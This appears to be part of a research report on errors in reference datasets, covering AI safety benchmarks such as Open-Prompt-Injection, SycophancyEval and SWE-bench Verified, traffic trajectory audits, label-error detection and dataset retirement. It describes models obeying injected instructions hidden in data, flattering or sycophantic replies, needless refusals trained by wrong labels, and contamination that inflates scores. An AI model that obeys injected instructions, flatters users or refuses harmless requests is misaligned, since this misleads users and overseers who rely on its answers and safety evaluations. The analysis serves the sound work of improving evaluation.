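Barrios and Barrios tested two small open models on 150 pairs of scenes, one unsafe and one safe. They phrased the requests as a user would, without mentioning safety, and had three other language models judge whether each reply warned of any risk. Qwen3.5-2B gave a warning for 55% of the unsafe scenes and 45% of the safe ones, while LFM2.5-VL-3B warned in about a quarter of both. Yet when asked directly for a safety label, both models rated the unsafe scene as riskier in at least 92% of the same pairs. A model can therefore do well on a benchmark that asks for safety labels, yet give a user standing on a railway track advice about shutter speeds without mentioning the danger.

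### Labels that record something else

Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, found clearer label errors while testing a detector of bad behaviour. Jev is a commercial model from the company TypeSafe AI that answers questions about a conversation with probabilities. Guo and colleagues ran it on 44 benchmarks covering ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). One person then read 311 items from 24 of the benchmarks, mostly items on which Jev disagreed with the recorded label:

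| Verdict | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jev was wrong | 79 | 25% |
| The rule or definition behind the label was wrong | 89 | 29% |
| A judge's or annotator's decision was doubtful | 46 | 15% |
| The label and another reasonable reading differ | 75 | 24% |
| Unclassified | 22 | 7% |

These shares are not error rates for the benchmarks, because the reader looked mainly at disagreements, and 83 of the 89 faulty rules or definitions come from a single benchmark. The reader's verdicts may also favor Jev, since every label error turns an apparent mistake by the detector into a success. No second reader checked them. Disagreement with Jev is by itself weak evidence of a label error. On 1,360 replies, each rated by five people, Jev and the usual automatic scorer disagreed 116 times, and the human ratings agreed with Jev in 57 of those cases.

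The most serious defects are objective and show up in simple counts. Open-Prompt-Injection tests whether a model obeys instructions hidden in its data. In one item, the model is supposed to decide whether a text is hateful, but the text ends with an instruction to decide whether a message is spam. The model answers "spam", which shows that it obeyed the hidden instruction, but the benchmark counts this as a successful defence because "spam" is the wrong answer. The attack succeeded in 211 of 300 cases (70%) by the official labels, but in 293 (98%) by Guo and colleagues' corrected labels. The error made a vulnerable model look safer, and it would make a more capable model look worse, because that model would get more of the injected tasks right.

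An error in SycophancyEval has the opposite effect. In one part of this benchmark, users suggest an answer to a trivia question, and any wrong reply is labelled sycophantic. But the small model that Guo and colleagues tested was wrong on 44 of 50 questions even when the user suggested nothing. Under the official labels, 123 of its 150 replies are sycophantic, but only 15 of the 56 replies that could have moved towards the user's suggestion did so. Comparing the model's answers with and without a suggestion would separate sycophancy from ignorance.

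In a test of gender bias, the program that read the judge's verdicts searched for the text "MALE_MORE", which also occurs inside "FEMALE_MORE". This bug made it record the wrong direction of bias for 65 of the 79 stories in which the judge had found a difference between the sexes.

In other cases the result depended heavily on which model did the judging. AbstentionBench includes questions that a model should decline to answer because nobody can know the answer. Guo and colleagues had two language models judge the same replies using the same official instructions. One judged that the tested model had hidden its uncertainty in 97.3% of cases, and the other in 47.3%.

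All the tested models were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, so these failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the faults in the scoring rules would affect a model of any size.

### How much safety benchmarks rely on automatic judges

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 79% use pass or fail rates as their main or only measure, and that benchmarks typically treat the verdicts of an automatic labeller or a language model judge as correct.

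When a model passes nearly every test item, a few wrong labels could account for all its recorded failures. In one benchmark that the review cites, the older model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm. The remaining 2.2% is about one request in 45, and if those requests were actually harmless, every recorded failure would be a labeling error.

A judge that usually agrees with people can still miss the cases that matter. If 53 of 54 replies are safe, a judge that calls every reply safe agrees with the correct labels 98% of the time but misses the only unsafe one. In a similar case, a pilot by Reynolds had a language model judge 54 outputs. Its agreement with Reynolds's own labels ranged from 66.7% to 98.1%, depending on the type of judgement, but it matched none of the risk ratings for outputs that Reynolds had marked as risky, even though it was shown the correct behaviour.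 The pilot used only 18 test items, and nobody else had checked Reynolds's labels, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

Yu and colleagues' own demonstration has a similar weakness. They built a benchmark of conversations with troubled teenagers and used a language model to grade the replies. The model's grade exactly matched an expert's on 77% of 30 sampled items. In conversations about suicide attempts, 12.5% of replies were inadequate for each of two chatbots and 9.7% for a third. That difference of 2.8 percentage points is small compared with the 23% of sampled items on which the model and the expert disagreed, although some of those disagreements may have been by a single grade.

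### The inability argument

Developers can argue that a model is safe to release because it cannot do a particular kind of harm, even if someone asks it to. This is called an inability argument, and it has the following steps:

1. A model that could cause the harm could also do the tasks in the test.
2. The testers got the best performance out of the model.
3. A model that can do the tasks gets a high score.
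4. This model got a low score.
5. Therefore it cannot cause the harm, and as far as this harm is concerned, release is safe.

The first premise fails if the harm requires easier skills than the test. The second fails if the model refuses to try, or if the testers give it poor tools. OpenAI notes that GPT-4's score on one version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the software that connected the model to the task. The conclusion also holds only if nobody makes the model more capable after release, for example by building better tools for it.

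Flawed test items can make a model seem less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. Suppose a company tests whether its model can break into computer networks. The test has 100 tasks, and the company will add safeguards if the model solves at least 60. Thirty of the tasks are unsolvable because the answer key is wrong or a necessary file is missing. The model solves 56 of the 70 sound tasks, which is 80%, but its official score is 56%, so the company releases it without the safeguards.

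If a share *e* of the tasks is unsolvable and the model solves a share *a* of the others, the earlier formula for observed accuracy reduces to:

observed score = (1 − *e*)·*a*

If 30% of a test's tasks are broken and can't be passed, no model can score above 70%. A company that planned to act when a model could do 60% of the tasks would then act only when the model could do 86% of the working ones (60/70). If half the tasks were broken, no model could reach the 60% threshold. A larger test with the same share of broken tasks would have the same ceiling, and its narrower margin of error would make the false result look more certain.

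A model can gain points by matching a wrong answer key, but this should be rare when a task has many possible wrong answers, and every model in the HLE-Verified audit scored higher after the corrections. Leaked answers and checks that accept bad solutions make a model look more capable than it is. This is the safer error for an inability argument, because the likely result is an unnecessary safeguard.

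### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench is the best-documented case. Each of its tasks comes from a problem that programmers reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. A model gets the report and the code, and its solution has to pass tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI used the benchmark as one of several measures of whether a model had reached the "Medium" level of risk from autonomous behaviour under its Preparedness Framework.

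The tests sometimes check for things that are not in the report. In one task, a solution had to produce a warning with exactly the same wording as the original fix. The programmers had settled on that wording in a discussion that the model could not read. Such tasks still look solvable because the programmers' own solution passes the tests in every task.

In 2024, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three people reviewed each task, and OpenAI rejected it if any of them saw a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI then chose 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. If unsolvable tasks had caused the whole difference, they would have made up about 52% of the original. The real share is probably lower, because the new selection was also easier. Fewer than 10% of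 its tasks would take an experienced programmer more than an hour, compared with about 22% before. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so easier tasks explain only part of the difference.

Even this strict review missed many faults. For the 2026 audit, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. In 35.5% of these tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the report never mentioned. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the report did not specify. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

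The audit found 82 flawed tasks. If all of them were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, which could have looked like a slowdown in AI progress rather than a shortage of remaining solvable tasks.

Contamination made the scores even harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the report did not specify, but the model's written reasoning included the approximate version in which the project had added it. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three reproduced details of some original tasks or fixes.

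A model that scores 80.9% solves about 404 of the 500 tasks. If it solved none of the 82 flawed tasks, it solved 97% of the other 418. If it solved 31 of the flawed tasks from memory, it solved 89% of the others, and it may have remembered some of those solutions too. Readers therefore cannot tell from the score alone how well the model repairs unfamiliar software.

The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong solutions. It covered tasks that o3 often failed, which are a good place to look for tests that reject correct solutions, but tests that accept wrong ones would mostly be among the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not examine.

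OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and has asked other developers to do the same. It recommends SWE-bench Pro, in which it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now marks SWE-bench Verified as "Flawed", although its evaluations still use 484 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI does not name any model whose risk level changed because of the corrections, but the error is large enough that risk assessments based on the old scores are worth checking.

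### Wrong labels in safety training

Developers also use labels to train models to refuse harmful requests and to prefer better replies. Labelling a harmless request as harmful trains a model to refuse needlessly, and labelling a harmful reply as acceptable trains it to comply with harmful requests.

Random errors mostly weaken training on human preferences. If people prefer the safer of two replies in a share *p* of comparisons, and a share *e* of the recorded preferences is reversed at random, the safer reply wins in a share *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* of the records. When *p* is 90% and *e* is 10%, that share is 82%, so the training signal is weaker but still favors the safer reply.

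It is hard to tell how many real preference labels are wrong. The error count in the HH-RLHF audit varied fivefold depending on how many judges had to agree. Many preferences are also matters of taste, so a better judge might not settle the number.

Systematic labelling errors can teach a model the wrong behaviour. If a developer used Open-Prompt-Injection's labels as a training reward, a model could earn the reward by obeying hidden instructions and getting the answers wrong. Another part of SycophancyEval is meant to detect feedback that flatters the user by leaving out criticism. Guo and colleagues found that 15 of the 30 replies it marked as flattering named a flaw in the user's argument in their first sentence. Training a model to avoid replies marked as flattering would discourage some honest criticism, and a test with the same labels would record the change as an improvement.

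## How is a reference dataset audited for errors?

An auditor can test whether a dataset's values are plausible and consistent, or compare some of them with outside evidence, such as the original video or a new expert judgement. Plausibility tests are easy enough to run on every value, but they miss errors that look normal. Checking a random sample against outside evidence is the most dependable way to estimate the number of errors. AI models now make it much easier to find suspicious labels, but they may make the same mistakes as the models they help to evaluate.

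### Testing trajectories without the video

The simplest test is to calculate every vehicle's acceleration and count the values that no car could produce. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (Laughter, 2026) set the limit at 8 metres per second squared in either direction, roughly the hardest braking a car can manage on a dry road. In 822,712 records from a drone above an expressway in Nanjing, only 0.046% of the accelerations exceeded it.

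A limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, catches smaller errors. At ten frames per second, a one-centimetre error in a single position changes the calculated acceleration by at most 2 metres per second squared, which is easy to overlook, but it changes the jerk by up to 30 metres per second cubed. A driver who goes from coasting to braking at 8 metres per second squared within half a second produces a jerk of only 16 metres per second cubed.

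Smoothing can also bring data within these limits. The Nanjing recordings have 24 frames per second, so independent position errors of one centimetre would produce an acceleration error of about 14 metres per second squared. The low share of impossible values is therefore better evidence of smoothing than of accurate positions.

The auditor also checks whether the recorded positions, speeds and accelerations agree, by calculating speed from the positions and comparing it with the recorded speed, then doing the same for acceleration. Laughter found a typical difference of 0.052 metres per second for speed, or 0.4% of the median speed, and 0.134 metres per second squared for acceleration, or 27% of the median size. The recorded accelerations were also smoother than the calculated ones. Laughter concluded that the data needed no reconstruction, but the comparison cannot show whether the filter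 removed real hard braking, which matters for a risk measure based on acceleration.

If the position and speed columns disagree, someone usually processed them separately. Agreement is weaker evidence, because software often calculates the speeds from the positions. If the software counts a metre of road twice, the calculated speed rises to match the false positions.

A more demanding check, which FHWA calls platoon consistency, compares each vehicle with the one ahead. The auditor calculates the gap between them by subtracting the follower's front position and the leader's length from the leader's front position. The gap should never be negative, but small speed errors can add up to an impossible gap even when both trajectories look reasonable. For example, suppose two cars drive 10 metres apart at 15 metres per second, and the follower's recorded speed is 3% too high. Positions reconstructed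 from the recorded speeds will show the cars overlapping after about 22 seconds.

But a negative gap can be correct. Where the on-ramp joins I-80, the outside lane is more than 5 metres wide, and Coifman and Li found vehicles travelling side by side in it. An auditor who changed those gaps would add errors to correct data. The test also misses many real errors, because a 20-metre gap becomes negative only if it is understated by more than 20 metres.

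Spectral analysis separates a speed record into slow and fast oscillations. A record with ten frames per second can show up to five oscillations per second. Drivers in traffic change speed over seconds, so strong oscillations several times a second must be mostly noise, and their size indicates how much noise there is. If the fast oscillations are almost absent, someone has probably filtered the data. *On the assessment of vehicle trajectory data accuracy* applies this test to the NGSIM datasets, along with tests of jerk and consistency. Spectral analysis cannot distinguish an error that builds up over ten seconds from actual driving, since real speed changes in a jam take about as long.

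Plotting the median speed of all vehicles against their position on the road reveals errors that recur at the same place, such as the false surges at NGSIM's camera boundaries. The check needs only the published numbers. Coifman and Li call it simple but powerful, though they add that the errors become evident "once we know what to look for". Real road features can also change speeds. For instance, one lane at I-80 slows down ahead of the on-ramp. A peak is therefore more suspicious if it appears in several lanes and coincides with a camera boundary. The plot doesn't reveal a scale error that is the same along the whole road, because such an error produces no peak.

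### Measuring the gap between two cameras

Coifman and Li's partial-trajectory method measures how far two camera views overlap, or how much road is missing between them. It needs separate tracks from each camera, before anyone has joined or smoothed them. For each lane, it works as follows:

1. Keep only the last 7.6 metres of each track in the first camera and the first 7.6 metres of each track in the second.
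2. Assume a distance between these two stretches, from an overlap of 6 metres to a gap of 24 metres.
3. Take a vehicle from the first camera and pair it with every vehicle that the second camera recorded from 10 seconds earlier to 20 seconds later. Fit one smooth curve (a cubic polynomial) through both pieces of each pair, and keep the pair with the best fit.
4. Repeat this for all vehicles faster than 32 km/h and add up the errors of the best fits. Slower vehicles might stop in the gap, which a cubic curve describes poorly.
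5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other distances. The distance with the smallest total error is the estimate.

For example, suppose a car drives at a steady 10 metres per second and crosses a real gap of 10 metres in one second. If the auditor assumes the gap is 15 metres, the car must have averaged 15 metres per second while out of view, despite travelling at 10 before and after, and a smooth curve fits that motion badly. The auditor will pair some vehicles incorrectly, but these mismatches add about the same error at every assumed distance, while the correct pairs all fit best near the true distance.

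To test the scale, the auditor ignores more and more of one camera's view near the boundary and estimates the distance again each time. After allowing for the ignored road, the estimate should stay the same. If one camera's coordinates overstate distances by 3%, the estimate will drift by about 0.7 metres over 24 metres of ignored road. The auditor then multiplies that camera's positions by a series of factors, such as 0.98, 0.99 and 1.01, and chooses the one that removes the drift. As a control, Coifman and Li placed both stretches inside a single camera's view, where the scale could not change, and the estimate drifted by less than 8 centimetres.

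The method compares neighbouring cameras, so it would miss a scale error they all share. It also requires their clocks to agree, because a delay between two cameras can look like a gap. It cannot detect tracking errors in the middle of a view.

### Why the source video matters

Suppose one car follows another at the same speed, 10 metres behind. Over four seconds, the tracking software lets the follower's position drift forward by 4 metres. The false speed is about 1 metre per second and builds up gradually, so the acceleration and jerk look normal. The recorded speed agrees with the positions, and the recorded gap never falls below 6 metres. The drift is too slow to stand out in a spectrum, and one car hardly affects a median. The data therefore pass every plausibility test, but they contain a time-to-collision (TTC) of about 6 seconds, even though the real gap stayed at 10 metres.

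Coifman and Li describe a quick way to find such drifts in the video. The auditor cuts the same thin line of pixels, running along the middle of a lane, from every frame and places the lines side by side in time order. Each vehicle appears in the resulting image as a slanted stripe. The auditor then shifts each line back by the distance the vehicle has travelled according to its recorded trajectory. If the trajectory is right, the stripe becomes flat. Any remaining wobble is the position error, and an error of a metre is obvious because the stripe is only a few metres high.

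The method also works on other datasets. In Cityflow, a benchmark for vehicle-tracking software, Coifman and Li found a car whose recorded speed peaked at 47 pixels per frame and was sometimes negative, as if it were reversing. When they flattened the stripe by hand and recalculated the speed, it peaked at 27.5 and was never negative.

Auditors can use video to check whether a recorded position matches the vehicle in the image, but they need landmarks at known distances to convert pixels to metres. Coifman and Li needed a new aerial photo for this. As an independent check, they also compared NGSIM's speeds, which changed in steps, with those of an instrumented car in similar traffic, which varied smoothly. The comparison showed that NGSIM's pattern was unrealistic, but it could not give the error for any particular vehicle because the car had not driven through the filmed section. Measuring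 that error requires an instrumented car that appears in the video and has a clock that agrees with the video's.

### Finding suspicious labels with a classifier

A trained classifier can indicate which labels look unusual. Northcutt and colleagues used a method called confident learning to choose which labels people should check. A classifier might repeat the labels of items it was trained on, so the auditor splits the data into parts and assesses each part with a classifier trained on the others.

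The classifier gives each item a probability for every category. A fixed cut-off such as 50% would work badly, because classifiers are more confident about some categories than others. Confident learning calculates a separate threshold for each category *j*:

*t*ⱼ = average probability of *j* among the items labelled *j*

In the following made-up example, people have labelled eight photos as cats or dogs:

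| Photo | Label | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cat | 0.95 | 0.05 | Cat |
| B | Cat | 0.90 | 0.10 | Cat |
| C | Cat | 0.75 | 0.25 | Cat |
| D | Cat | 0.20 | 0.80 | Dog |
| E | Dog | 0.15 | 0.85 | Dog |
| F | Dog | 0.35 | 0.65 | Dog |
| G | Dog | 0.45 | 0.55 | Neither |
| H | Dog | 0.65 | 0.35 | Neither |

The threshold for cats is the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.75 and 0.20, which is 0.70. For dogs it is 0.60. A photo counts as a cat or dog only if its probability for that category reaches the threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, it counts as the category with the highest probability. Photo D has the label "cat" but counts as a dog. The classifier gives photo H a higher probability of being a cat than a dog, but its cat probability of 0.65 is below the cat threshold, so the photo doesn't count as an error.

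The method then estimates the share of wrong labels. Of the four photos labelled "cat", three count as cats and one as a dog. Of the four labelled "dog", only two count, both as dogs, and the method scales them up to represent all four. The estimate is therefore one wrong label in eight. Finally, the method ranks the photos by the probability of their own label minus the highest probability of any other label, and flags the lowest-ranked photos, as many as the estimated number of wrong labels. Here it flags D, whose score is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60.

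Confident learning assumes that the chance of a particular mistake depends only on an item's true category. In practice, unusual images can mislead the method. For example, it flagged a correctly labelled photo of an aeroplane because the photo showed the view from the cockpit over the nose. It also misses errors that the classifier has learned to repeat. In ImageNet, experts found label errors in 41% of the flagged images they reviewed and 16% of the unflagged ones, but there were so many more unflagged images that they contained about 70% of all the errors.

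### Asking several people

A flagged label may be correct, so someone has to look at the item. Using several annotators reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. A majority vote doesn't correct mistakes that the annotators share, as when five people who have never heard of a camel spider all call it a scorpion.

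In the ImageNet review, one photo's original label was "tick" and the classifier's suggestion was "scorpion". Northcutt and colleagues also let the workers answer "both" or "neither", but the workers agreed on "scorpion". The suggested labels probably affect the answers, because a label can seem right to someone who doesn't know a better one. On images that both groups reviewed, the experts chose "neither" for 10.6% and the crowd workers for 6.4%.

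The number of corrections also depends on how many votes a new label needs. The ImageNet review required three votes out of five and produced 1,428 corrections, while requiring a unanimous vote would have left 468. Auditors should therefore publish the individual votes so that others can apply a stricter or looser rule.

Expert reviews are much more expensive than crowd reviews. The experts spent an average of 67 seconds per image, and at least two reviewed each one. At that speed, reviewing all 50,000 ImageNet images twice would take about 1,860 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. At the $7.20 an hour that Northcutt and colleagues paid, crowd workers spending 5 seconds per image could give five votes on each for about $2,500. Even the experts initially disagreed on 23% of the images and settled those together.

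### Asking many models

Test questions often come with a free source of evidence, because dozens of models have already answered them. If most models reject the official answer, it may be wrong, or the question may just be hard. The pattern of answers helps to tell these cases apart:

| Share matching the official answer | Weaker models | Stronger models | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 10% | 60% | Hard question, correct answer |
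| Question 2 | 60% | 10% | Wrong official answer |

If the two groups are equally large, 35% of all models match the official answer on both questions, so a simple count would treat them alike. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, uses the difference between strong and weak test-takers. Land and Bikel use a version with four parameters for each question:

probability of matching the official answer = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

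Here *θ* is the model's ability, estimated from all its answers, and *b* is the question's difficulty. The parameter *a* describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A very weak model matches the official answer with probability *c*, and a very strong one with probability *d*. For a good question, *d* should be close to 1.

Land and Bikel fit the formula to each question twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once at 0. With *d* at 0, the curve falls as ability rises, so stronger models are less likely to give the official answer. If this curve fits better, the official answer is suspicious, and the size of the improvement in fit determines the question's place in the queue for review.

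They compared this ranking with simpler ones, using verdicts from GPT-5.4, which had read other models' arguments for and against each official answer. These are the shares of wrong labels among the 200 most suspicious items, leaving out matters of taste:

| Ranking method | Wrong labels in the top 200 |
|---|---|
| Item response theory, comparing the two curves | 95.0% |
| Disagreement among the ten strongest models | 91.5% |
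| Disagreement among all models | 73.5% |

Most of the benefit evidently comes from relying on strong models. The more complicated method also needs many models. With all 114, 98% of the top 100 labels it flagged were wrong. The share fell to 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven, slightly below the 75% for simple disagreement. A team with answers from only a few models can therefore use simple disagreement instead.

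Questions that every model answers the same way don't help compare the models' ability, so Land and Bikel removed them before fitting the curves. They inspected the 27 questions on which every general-purpose model gave an answer different from the official one, and judged 22 to be mislabelled and five to be matters of taste. But if every model agrees with a wrong official answer, the error can't be detected from the data.

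A question with tempting wrong options can also produce a suspicious pattern, because weak models may guess at random while strong ones all choose the same wrong option. The method flagged six of 165 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions whose wrong options are meant to be tempting. Land and Bikel could not judge the official answers to these six without specialist knowledge, so they counted them as correct, though some may be wrong.

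### Errors inherited from older benchmarks

The audit also traced wrong answers to their origin. GSM8K asks how many apples Marin and his neighbour Nancy eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The correct answer is 240, but the official answer is 150, as if Nancy ate only one a day. When other researchers turned GSM8K into a multiple-choice test, they kept 150 as the correct option and left out 240.

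Another error spread from one benchmark to another. The problem is to calculate how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along its curved path to the ground. The correct answer is 209.1 metres, as given in SciBench, an earlier collection of science problems. MMLU-Pro turned the problem into a multiple-choice question and marked 198.7 metres as correct, although 209.1 was among the options. JudgeBench, which tests whether models can recognise the better of two answers, then copied the mistake. Models have to choose between 198.7 and 202.7, which are both wrong, and they lose a point for choosing 202.7.

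An error can also multiply when it is copied into a new benchmark. RM-Bench, a test of reward models, has three versions of each good answer and three of each bad one, which makes nine comparisons. If the original label is wrong, all nine comparisons may be wrong. Anyone who builds a benchmark from older ones should therefore record where each item came from, so that they can apply a correction in the source to every copy.

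### What a count of errors can estimate

If people check only the flagged items, the errors they find give a lower bound on the dataset's error rate, like the 5.8% figure for ImageNet. To estimate the actual rate, an auditor needs to check a random sample, in which every item had the same chance of selection.

Suppose an auditor checks 400 random items and finds 12 errors, or 3%. Another sample would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for this uncertainty, is

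(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*·√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the share of errors in the sample, *n* is the sample size, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 12 errors in 400 items, it runs from 1.7% to 5.2%.

An auditor who finds no errors in a sample has not shown that the dataset has none. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* items is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For 300 items, this chance is about 5% when *r* is 1%, so the auditor can rule out error rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. This upper limit is approximately 3/*n*.

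| Items checked | Errors found | Plausible error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| 400 | 12 | 1.7% to 5.2% |
| 1,600 | 48 | 2.3% to 4.0% |
| 300 | 0 | up to 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | up to 0.1% |

Combining both designs is often the best use of a budget. The auditor checks all the flagged items, which yields many corrections, and a random sample of the rest to estimate how many errors the flags missed. The estimate of nearly 20% for ImageNet used this approach. Because the experts' sample included 1,000 unflagged images, the estimate is uncertain by about two percentage points either way.

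These calculations assume that the checked items are independent. Nine RM-Bench comparisons that share a wrong label are one error, so the auditor should sample the original questions instead of the comparisons. Errors in successive video frames are also related, so 3,000 frames of ten vehicles provide little evidence of how often tracking drifts. Checking a few frames from each of several hundred vehicles would be better.

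The calculations also assume that the reviewers are right. If 3% of labels are wrong, and reviewers catch 90% of these but also reject 2% of the correct labels, they will report an error rate of about 4.6%. When errors are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make up a large share of the reported errors, and a bigger sample doesn't correct this.

### AI models as auditors

AI models can help find mistakes that a benchmark's makers missed. MMLU-Pro's wrong answer to the hawk problem had already spread to JudgeBench when Land and Bikel's method flagged it from the pattern of the models' answers. A person then checked the problem and confirmed the error.

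Calculations suit this kind of audit because a person can check the disputed step and see which answer is right without relying on the model's reputation. It is harder to check a model's judgment of which of two chatbot replies is better, or whether a request is harmful, because there may be no single step that decides the answer.

The main danger is that the auditor makes the same mistakes as the model under test. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong official answer. A model answers 900 of the other 950 correctly. On the 50 faulty questions, it gives the true answer 30 times and repeats the official mistake 20 times. If the auditor knows and misses exactly the same things, it will correct only the 30 official answers on which the model was right:

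| | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Published answers | 900 + 20 | 92% |
| After the AI audit | 900 + 20 + 30 | 95% |
| All answers correct | 900 + 30 | 93% |

The audit correctly removed 30 errors, but the model's score is now less accurate than before, because the auditor found all the errors that had lowered the score and none of those that had raised it. If the auditor also "corrected" some right answers that both models get wrong, the score would rise even further.

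To guard against shared mistakes, Land and Bikel left out models whose answers were too similar to another's. GPT-5.4 was both the judge and one of the 114 models, so they repeated the analysis without its answers, and the ranking of suspicious items hardly changed. GPT-5.4's verdicts could still be wrong, since other models may have the same blind spots. Land and Bikel also reviewed the most suspicious items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes defended the official answer when both options were acceptable.

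Using an AI auditor from a different developer reduces the risk of shared mistakes, but models trained on similar text may still make the same ones. A better safeguard is to have people check a random sample of the items the AI auditor passed, without seeing its verdicts. The auditor should also have to provide a derivation, a source or a program that someone can run. Planting known errors in the dataset can show how many the auditor misses, though invented errors may be easier to find than real ones.

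### Choosing a method

The right audit depends on what the dataset has to support. For a particular safety claim, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Work out how many errors it would take to change the claim. A 15-point lead over another model can survive 3% wrong labels, while a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 cannot.
2. Run the inexpensive tests on the whole dataset.
3. Check the items that decide the claim against outside evidence. For a claim about near misses, these are the encounters with the lowest TTCs. For a claim about reliability, they are the model's apparent failures.
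4. Check a random sample of the other items, large enough for the margin in step 1. This catches real near misses that the data hide and wrong answers that the answer key accepts.

The data and the budget determine which tests to use:

| Available data | Small budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories without video | Limits on acceleration and jerk, agreement between columns, gaps, spectra, median speed by position | New recordings of the same road with an independent sensor |
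| Trajectories with video | Flattened stripes for the vehicles that decide the claim and a few hundred random ones | Partial-trajectory tests at every camera boundary, then re-extraction |
| Labelled images, text or sound | Confident learning, with people checking the worst flags and 300 to 400 random items | Several experts for each flagged item and a larger random sample |
| Test questions with answers from a few models | Disagreement among the strongest models, with a person checking each suspicious answer | Independent experts who solve a random sample without seeing the official answers |
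| Test questions with answers from about 30 models or more | Item response theory, with a person checking the top of the list | The same, plus experts for a random sample of unflagged questions |

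## What should a field do when a standard dataset is found to be flawed?

When researchers find errors in a standard dataset, its maintainers should put a warning where people download it and publish a corrected version under a new version number. The field should then rerun the analyses whose results the errors could overturn. A paper about the errors is not enough. Biologists have known since the 1960s that some standard cell cultures contain the wrong cells, but in 2017 they were still publishing research on such cultures under the wrong names.

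### Why a correction does not spread by itself

One reason researchers keep using a flawed dataset is that new results have to be comparable with old ones. A researcher who tests a new model on corrected data can't compare its score with published scores and has to rerun all the competing models. Using the old data is less work, and reviewers expect the familiar benchmark.

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI developers gain little by dropping a benchmark on which their models do well, since the change can invalidate their earlier claims. The benchmark's makers may also want to protect their own work.

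Up to 10% of the test images in CIFAR, a dataset of small photos, had duplicates in the training set, so other researchers replaced the duplicates and released a cleaner version called ciFAIR. But *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers kept using the original. It attributes this to poor communication and to copies being hosted in many places, though researchers probably also wanted scores they could compare with earlier results.

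Papers also tend to name a dataset without its version. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, looked at how researchers cite 38 datasets of faces and people. None of the datasets had a DOI, an identifier that still works when a web address changes. In 42 of 446 cases, they could not work out which dataset a paper meant. Similarly, "NGSIM" can mean the original files, the reconstructed ones, the re-extracted ones or a version that somebody smoothed privately.

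Finally, copies and derived datasets stay in circulation. Peng and colleagues followed two datasets that their owners withdrew in April 2019. DukeMTMC contains video of people on a university campus, and MS-Celeb-1M is a Microsoft collection of photographs of supposed celebrities. In a sample of about a fifth of the papers that cited these datasets or their derivatives, they found 73 uses of DukeMTMC and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M in 2020. Scaled up to all the citing papers, that is roughly 365 and 270 uses that year, mostly through derived datasets.

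The owners withdrew these datasets after criticism about privacy and consent, not because of measurement errors. They did not clearly tell researchers to stop using them. The MS-Celeb-1M page contained only filler text, and Microsoft told a newspaper that "the research challenge is over". The numbers show that quietly deleting a dataset does little to stop its use, but a clear notice might work better.

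NGSIM has spread in the same way. *FollowNet* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) combines more than 80,000 car-following episodes from five public sources into a benchmark for driver models. Its 1,930 episodes from I-80 come from "rebuilt data" because the original contains "some noise". The rebuilt data is presumably Montanino and Punzo's reconstruction, which covers the same 15 minutes. If so, FollowNet also contains the stretches of road that NGSIM's software counted twice, an error Coifman and Li had described the year before.

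People who download FollowNet would find the flaw hard to notice. For each episode, it gives only the gap between the two cars, their speeds and the difference in speed. Without positions along the road, nobody can tell from these files when a car crossed from one camera's view into the next.

Derived datasets can also add mistakes. FollowNet's results include a collision rate of 116.44% for one model, which is impossible. Dividing the number of crashes by the number of test episodes shows that the column headed "%" gives rates per thousand. On the I-80 episodes, the worst model crashed 5 times in about 290 tests, a rate of 1.7%, but the printed figure is 17.30%.

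### Warn, annotate, correct, replace or retire

| Option | When it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | People know of errors but have not measured them all | Each user has to work out the consequences |
| Annotate | Someone can say which items or places are affected | Checking the items one by one |
| Correct and version | There is good evidence of the true values | Old and new results are no longer comparable |
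| Replace | The errors run through the data, or the answers have leaked | Collecting or measuring the data again |
| Retire | The dataset misleads people in its main use | The field loses a shared yardstick |

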